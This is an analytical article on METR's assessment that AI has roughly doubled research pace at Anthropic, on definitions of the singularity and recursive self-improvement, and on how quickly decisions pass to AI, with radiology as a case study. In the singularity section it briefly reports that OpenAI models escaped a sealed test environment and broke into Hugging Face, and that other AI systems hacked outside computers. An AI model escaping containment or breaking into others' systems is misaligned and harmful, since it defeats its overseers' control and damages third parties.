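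Including other developers' models lowers the estimated acceleration to about 1.4 times the earlier rate, according to Globaia's summary of the findings. The estimate may be lower because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which METR lists among the ways it could be overstating the change. If so, part of the doubling is Anthropic catching up with its rivals. But METR had this depth of access only at Anthropic, so the wider comparison probably misses the strongest unreleased models elsewhere. The 1.4 figure is the more cautious estimate for the industry, but neither estimate is precise.

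The result depends heavily on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders who saw only public models would therefore have had much weaker evidence of a faster trend.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled, for example, AI alone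 would have raised it to about 1.8 times the original.

This is much stronger evidence that AI helps research than that AI runs it. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain comes mainly from AI assisting people. According to Globaia, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers see early signs of such contributions. So a company can apparently double its pace while people still choose what to research. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration within a year, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived and isn't confident in its current view.

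### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Anthropic employees report far larger gains than the test scores show. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. METR later found that staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was about double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The later figures come from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system.

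The three figures, 4, about 6 and 12, don't measure the same quantity, so the increase may not reflect rapid growth. The first is a median and the last is an average, which a few very high answers can raise. People who get the newest model and answer a poll about it may also be the ones who gain most from it.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that even the March figure, taken literally, is very unlikely. It would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Anthropic also expects that the real gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Even if employees do their own tasks several times faster, the company's models may improve only twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish.

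Controlled measurements are another reason for caution. In METR's experiment in early 2025, software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. METR (2026) believes AI probably speeds developers up more now, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Measuring developers' speed this way gets harder as they give more work to agents.

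### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's findings harder to check. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable concern if faster AI development is dangerous, but the redactions also leave the company under review in control of the evidence about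 how fast it is moving. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of faster progress. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The 1.9 deserves more weight than the 80 percent because it rests on a stated index and interval, whereas the main support for the 80 percent, a judgement, has not been disclosed. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that check was dropped partway through the project. Anthropic estimates the share at 6 percent of the computing power it uses for AI research.

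### Anthropic's own risk reports

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" from AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely. The company therefore has to judge whether it has reached its own threshold for these costly precautions.

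METR has twice criticised how Anthropic made that judgement. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), METR said that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before it could replace researchers entirely. Staff who still direct the work report large gains, which suggests that this omission was serious.

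In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording suggested more precision than the evidence supported.

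In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On November 2, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

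That reading is plausible but uncertain. METR's estimate of about two applies to well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers overall progress. The baselines may also differ. If Anthropic improved unusually slowly between March 2024 and October 2025, its fastest sustained rate before AI helped much could have been higher, and doubling that rate would require faster progress.

Since October, six METR employees have had roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk staff, under a separate arrangement described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

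## What a singularity would require, and what has been measured

METR estimates that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. Some people would call such a speedup the start of a singularity. Whether they are right depends as much on how "singularity" is defined as on whether the estimate is accurate. In 2026 prominent people used the word in several senses, often without saying which they meant.

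### Good, Vinge and the statements of 2026

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for a singularity in 1965. He argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The psychologist Gary Marcus quotes the passage in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*.

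The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" in the title of a 1993 essay. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney summarise his definition in DT Next: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, and progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Vinge expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Vinge's definition adds the loss of prediction and control to Good's, which covers only what a machine can do. A machine could meet Good's definition and still improve slowly enough for people to keep up.

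Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in the summer of 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk had announced the singularity a few weeks before Altman, citing AI systems that hacked outside computers and solved open maths problems. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity stood in the "foothills" of the singularity, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up".

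Marcus complains that none of the chief executives defined "singularity". Musk's examples concern how capable AI is and how well people contain it, but don't show that AI is improving itself. Hassabis made a weaker claim than Altman, because his word "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the term for people merging with AI through brain implants, which hasn't happened.

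The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Business Insider that people might not notice a singularity, just as someone falling into a black hole sees nothing change at the point of no return. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, by contrast, told Live Science that people often wrongly think they are at the turning point, because from any point on an exponential curve the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat. Feeling that we are at the turning point is therefore no evidence that we are.

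"Recursive self-improvement" is just as ambiguous. METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to its own improvement, some for feedback strong enough to cause faster than exponential growth, and others only for fully autonomous improvement. Even Anthropic uses two definitions, and recursive self-improvement is well under way by only one of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says "we are not there yet". In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined it more broadly as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" and called it the main driver of recent advances, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

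### How feedback could speed up or fade

Good skipped a step when he wrote "unquestionably". A better machine may be a better researcher, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared these two effects in a model of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI does all the research and only the software improves, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

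Their key quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research effort ever spent on it. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the effort needed for the next one by 2^(1/r). But the same chips running software that is twice as good also do twice as much research a month. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives

time for next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for last doubling

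If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much effort as the last, but that effort arrives twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 41 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much effort as the last, so it takes twice as long. Software then keeps improving, but more and more slowly, with doublings taking 12, 24, 48 months and so on.

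| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 31 years | Over 1,000 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4 years | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |

A singularity depends on whether r is above or below 1, but values just above and just below 1 produce similar progress at first. With r = 1.2, software completes five doublings, becoming 32 times as efficient, only a year sooner than with r = 1.

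Nothing real can double infinitely many times in 41 months, so some limit must stop the process, and the practical question is how much progress happens first. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to the work with Eth, Davidson estimates about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Even people who take the feedback seriously mostly expect a large but finite speedup.

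### What is known about r

To estimate r, researchers have to count doublings of both software efficiency and research effort. Efficiency doublings are easier to count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. That means efficiency doubled about nine and a half times in seven years. If total research effort doubled six times over the same period, r was about 1.6, but if it doubled 12 times, r was about 0.8.

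There is no good public count of research effort, which would have to include the number of researchers, their skill and the computing power they used for experiments. That computing power also grew enormously, and if it caused much of the improvement in software, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, which is the case the model describes. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds suggestive evidence that r is above 1 but describes this as highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models are misspecified. It recommends targeted experiments over further analysis of the historical figures.

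Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming that AI does all the research. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs when a 1 percent improvement in software raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent. Part of that response is direct, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The rest comes through AI, as better software makes models more capable and more capable models do more research:

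direct effect + (effect of software on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, and software that is 1 percent better makes models 0.5 percent more capable. If each 1 percent gain in capability adds 0.8 percent to research, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows once outside inputs stop growing. If each gain adds 1.4 percent instead, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. In industries from farming to semiconductors, where only the direct effect operates, economists have found values well below 1, so steady progress has required a growing number of researchers.

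Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with the fourfold gain required. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger.

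The 9 percent relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people have overestimated before, so the true gap may be wider. The gap may also have narrowed somewhat, because the calculation came out in September, before METR published its evidence from unreleased models. METR calls it very loose and a first draft.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

While people or slow experiments still do part of the research, that part limits the gain from AI. Computer engineers describe such limits with Amdahl's law:

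speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of it ten times as fast. The 90 days shrink to nine and the other ten remain, so the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days.

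Making AI 100 times as fast instead of ten raises the speed-up only to 9.2. Keeping AI ten times as fast but giving it nine of the remaining ten days of work has the same effect. A company near this point therefore gains as much by handing over most of the remaining work as by making its AI ten times faster, so it has a strong reason to hand over judgement and review as well as coding.

AI's speed on well-defined work has risen sharply. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But this task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so the results show that s is high and reveal little about p. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham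 and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to an apple-picking robot. A robot that clears the low branches in minutes may still be unable to reach the top of the tree.

Anthropic expects acceleration to compound even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because that choice makes up only a single-digit percentage of the work. Amdahl's law allows a large speed-up, but not one that compounds indefinitely. If people keep 5 percent of the work and do it no faster, the limit is a twentyfold speed-up, which would fit two decades of research into a year.

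Computing power may limit AI research more than the supply of researchers does. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra labour can replace chips in AI research. One version of their model implied that it can, but a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments implied that it mostly can't. If the second version is right, a company running a million excellent AI researchers could have most of them waiting for chips to run their experiments.

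### Thomas Kwa on the eightfold rise in code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used this kind of reasoning to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person implies. Kwa was giving a personal view, and some colleagues disagree with it.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then free only half their time, letting them produce at most twice as many results with twice as much code. Code output rose eightfold, so either the extra code is useful in itself or much of it is unnecessary.

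If a line of code is worth as much as before, a standard economic model that weights code and other work equally implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this figure barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce so much of it, which frees time for other work. If it is a good substitute, the speed-up was smaller, but more of the extra code is valuable.

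The company as a whole gains less, because research also needs chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that, with a fixed number of chips, the pace of research rises with the researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55. Researchers working 2.8 times as fast would then make research about 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI progress to bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so AI progress overall would be about 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and these would make research about 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast.

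The starting figure, an eightfold rise in code, is also uncertain. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.5 times as wordy as before and half of what remains isn't useful, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold, and each researcher's gain to 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. The calculation makes a strict coding bottleneck look unlikely, but it can't establish whether AI has doubled the pace of research without data on how much of the new code is useful.

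### The measured acceleration against each definition

AI progress can speed up without AI contributing to the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight and curved trends to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models could have sped up progress even if people had done all the research behind them.

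Progress can also be fast without accelerating. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Its examples are Claude models that managed tasks of four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Task length rose 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so growth slowed across these three models, though data from three models by one company are noisy.

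In the spring of 2026, after Claude Mythos jumped ahead of the trend on Anthropic's tests, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The jump might be a fluke, the result of an unusually large training run, a sign that models had learned general skills for long tasks, or the start of a feedback loop. He found the first two most plausible. METR's later evidence weakens both, because three more unreleased models stayed on the faster trend and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

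But even if AI did cause a doubling, r could still be 0.5. When a company first hands research to AI, its research effort increases sharply, so progress speeds up whatever r is. The pace then falls back as discoveries get harder if r is below 1, but keeps rising if r is above 1. To find out which is happening, a company would have to hold its staff and chips constant and track the pace of progress, which no leading company is likely to do.

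| Definition | What it requires | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback of any strength | AI helps to improve AI | Met |
| Anthropic's recursive self-improvement | AI designs and builds its successor without people | Not met |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up with constant outside inputs | Not shown; rough estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15% |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | AI far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | Not met, though AI surpasses people at some |
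| Vinge's singularity | Superhuman AI improves itself too fast to predict or control | Not met as a whole |
| Kurzweil's singularity | People merge with AI | Not met |

Altman's statement is therefore true only in the weakest sense, that AI helps to build better AI. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. Using AI this way doesn't show that anything unusual began in 2026.

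### Sceptics and their critics

Riemer and Peter argue that today's systems aren't recursive. Training sets a model's internal numbers, which don't change while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, learned nothing from the break-in. Making it smarter takes another training run, which people start.

All of this is accurate, but Good's argument requires only that one generation of machines design the next, not that a model rewrite itself, and a frozen model can do that. If Claude writes the code and runs the experiments behind a better Claude, the improvement passes from one model to the next through Anthropic. The stronger part of the objection is that people still start each round, which is why Anthropic's definition isn't met. Bostrom takes a middle position and sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He agrees that the inability to keep learning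 is a weakness, and compares working with AI to having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that machines could "surpass" people, because there is no single scale of intelligence on which to compare them. AI drafts contracts better than almost everyone but fails at things any child can do. This is a good argument against expecting a single dramatic moment when AI overtakes people. It is weaker against the feedback model, which requires only that AI be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this case, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities lag.

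Marcus tests the claim against ten tasks that AI should be able to do if it matched the best people, from writing Oscar-calibre screenplays to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By Marcus's count in the summer of 2026, AI could do at most two. In September OpenAI published its models' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems in mathematics, according to Todd. The list was therefore a poor guide to how soon discoveries would come. But Good's definition requires AI to surpass people at everything, so one clear failure shows that AI hasn't met it.

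Marcus writes that "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off", and blames greed for the failure to do so. A person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Marcus thinks ordinary safeguards would have prevented it. Crowcroft also blames poor security. They are probably right about that incident, but being able to switch off one machine doesn't mean anyone can slow an industry. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported it, while Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Even if every data centre had an off switch, technological growth could escape human control in Vinge's sense if each operator wanted a rival to stop first.

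People who expect much faster progress point out that nobody has found what would stop it. METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Two of the economists who made the feedback calculation list shortages of data, chips and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

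The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how soon such a takeoff might come. In spring 2026, with AI making researchers perhaps 1.6 times as productive, its default model implied that takeoff was about two years away, according to Todd. That result depends on the group's median assumptions about the same quantities that nobody has measured well.

### Whose forecasts have done best

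Careful forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If progress had become impossible to predict, as Vinge's definition of a singularity requires, the forecasts should have been too high as well as too low.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
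| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
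| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 (median) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when leaders promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

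*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has been among the most accurate forecasts, although many readers considered it extreme. Todd says that events overall have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it predicted, while Mowshowitz says that the speed-up of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Both can be right because the scenario covers much more than research speed.

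The optimists about capability deserve some credit for this record, but less than the table suggests, because people who always predict fast progress look right whenever progress is fast. Musk was right that AI would advance quickly, but he also promised human-level general intelligence by 2025, as Marcus notes. Forecasts over shorter periods were also better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were fairly close on two tests of software engineering and computer use, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

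Todd attributes the errors to assuming that the faster trend since 2024 might fade, and to treating a benchmark rise from 2 to 4 percent as a gain of two points rather than a doubling, comparable to a later rise from 10 to 20 percent. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the forecasts made after that were more accurate. This counts against Vinge's singularity having arrived, because forecasters could still improve their predictions by extending a trend.

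Predictions about AI's effects on the wider world should be judged separately from predictions about its capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly won that argument, but asks why the transformed world that some of them also predicted hasn't arrived.

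## Whether fast AI progress means a fast transfer of decisions

Hanania asks why rapidly improving AI hasn't yet transformed the world. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, offers an answer. They predicted that AI's largest economic and social effects would take decades, however fast the technology improved. By "normal" they mean that AI has to spread through the same slow institutions as earlier technologies did. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, since they call electricity and the internet normal too.

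### Invention, products, adoption and diffusion

The essay divides the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits then adapt. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as an example. Language models are the invention, AI code editors are the product, and people who make simple apps with them are the early adopters.

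Developing new AI methods can be very fast because a computer can practise without hurting anyone. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because each round happened on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever a system must learn from practice and mistakes are costly.

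Products often fail in ways that tests miss. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and a doctor who has done that already suspects sepsis and doesn't need the warning.

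Adoption takes time because people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Reorganising workplaces takes even longer. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, when factory owners had rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

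Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in consequential decisions, where safety concerns and regulators slow both adoption and reorganisation. Their main evidence is a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, for purposes such as assessing criminal risk, pricing insurance and protecting children. Most of these tools use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

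This shows that modern AI spreads slowly in such fields, but not that decisions pass to software slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the tools themselves have proliferated, and Robodebt showed that software can take over decisions without modern AI.

Harmful errors also slow adoption only if the organisation making the decision suffers the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. That fits driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, but not an insurer that saves money on every wrongful refusal or an army whose mistakes kill people on the other side. They accept that companies neglect safety when other people suffer the consequences, and they want regulation to stop this. Their argument therefore supports a slow transfer only where someone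 holds the decision-maker accountable for errors, rather than for all serious decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't predict that people will keep deciding each case. They think that requiring a person to approve every AI action usually ends with the person approving without looking, or with a less careful competitor winning. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops, and expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. In the benefits office, caseworkers would set the rules and watch the error rates while software settled most claims. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this human control, but under the four levels of delegation, the software would be acting and people could reverse its decisions.

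### Radiology ten years after Hinton's prediction

Radiology, the reading of X-rays and other scans, is the best-known test of whether capable AI quickly replaces professionals. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton clarified in 2025 that his prediction concerned only image analysis.

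The ten years have passed, and there are more radiologists than before. An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the growth in the United States at about 10 percent over the decade. The American College of Radiology puts it at 17.3 percent from 2014 to 2023. In Britain, the number of consultant radiologists rose by 4.3 percent in a year, to the equivalent of 4,396 full-time posts, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. That was still 32 percent fewer than the Royal College says the country needs.

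A lack of AI products doesn't explain this. Radiology accounts for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the United States (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). In Britain, 75 percent of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69 percent in 2024 (Royal College of Radiologists, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*).

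One reason is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. British consultants spend 48 percent of their time on it, so even software that read every scan perfectly would leave them with about half their work. Demand has also grown faster than staff. Between 2020 and 2025, complex scans rose by 5.9 percent a year and the workforce by 3.9 percent, leaving about 10 percent more complex scans per radiologist. In the United States, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a physician does the final reading, so a hospital that handed the reading to software would lose that income, however accurate the software was.

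Although the number of radiologists is a test of job losses, it is a poor measure of delegation, because a hospital could hire more doctors while its software made more of the diagnoses. In most departments, a radiologist still decides what a scan shows. AI helps to interpret images in 58 percent of British departments, and nearly three quarters of those say it has made no difference to their workload. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slowed down the reading of urgent stroke scans because its findings needed checking and were often wrong.

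AI has spread faster in cancer treatment. The share of British cancer centres using it rose from 63 to 81 percent in a year. Most of them use it to plan radiotherapy, where the software outlines tumours and healthy organs on a scan and an oncologist checks the outlines. Three quarters of those centres say it saves work. A misplaced outline could direct radiation at healthy tissue, so the risk of serious harm doesn't by itself make adoption slow. An oncologist can see at a glance much of what the software has drawn, whereas checking for a hidden tumour means reading the scan again.

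In breast screening, software can take over part of the decision itself. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the Australian state of New South Wales, software now replaces one of the two for women having their first screening, according to *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026). During a staged introduction, 20 percent fewer women were called back for more tests.

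In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the largest study behind the product tested the AI as an aid to radiologists. Among 463,094 German women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists who chose to use the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Because radiologists read all the images, the study doesn't show how many cancers the software would miss by itself. A missed cancer might go unnoticed until the next screening.

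Vara says that certification took ten years and that screening programmes won't adopt autonomous reading "tomorrow", since many national guidelines don't allow it. So far this looks like the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But the software is already installed. According to company documents, it is used in German screening for between 150,000 and more than 250,000 examinations a month. If the guidelines changed and the software cleared half of those examinations, at least 75,000 a month would be reported without a radiologist reading them. Because getting permission is the slow part, a field can delegate almost no decisions for a decade and then hand over a large share of them within months.

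### Replies from people who expect a faster transfer

Electrification was slow partly because firms had to rebuild their factories, whereas AI agents need much less new equipment. A benefits office, for example, already has computers, digital files and an internet connection. *Lab vs. Life*, an assessment of the essay on the blog Second Thoughts, suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, which firms had to change to use earlier technologies. An agent could read the office's manual and learn its old database without anyone redesigning either.

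Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that making a tool available doesn't mean people will use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users tried them on a given day. But the same example also supports the view that decisions could be transferred quickly. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically. Users didn't have to learn anything, because the company had changed the default. An insurer or a ministry could change the default for its caseworkers just as quickly.

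Another reply is that organisations that are slow to adopt AI will lose out to competitors. *Lab vs. Life* describes a scenario in which start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, pull ahead of cautious organisations. This is plausible for lenders, because applicants may take the first offer, and for armies and AI companies, which watch their rivals closely. The argument is weaker for courts, tax offices and welfare agencies, which have no competitors. In American radiology, payment rules discourage automation, because a hospital that automates the final reading loses money.

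Very capable AI could also speed up its own adoption, and Vara's experience gives some support to this idea. Vara says the obstacle to certification had little to do with how well the algorithms performed. It credits a second system that tracks each clinic's cancer detection and callback rates and returns the clinic to full human reading if those rates leave set limits. Better AI could build such monitoring systems sooner, connect software to old databases, and train staff.

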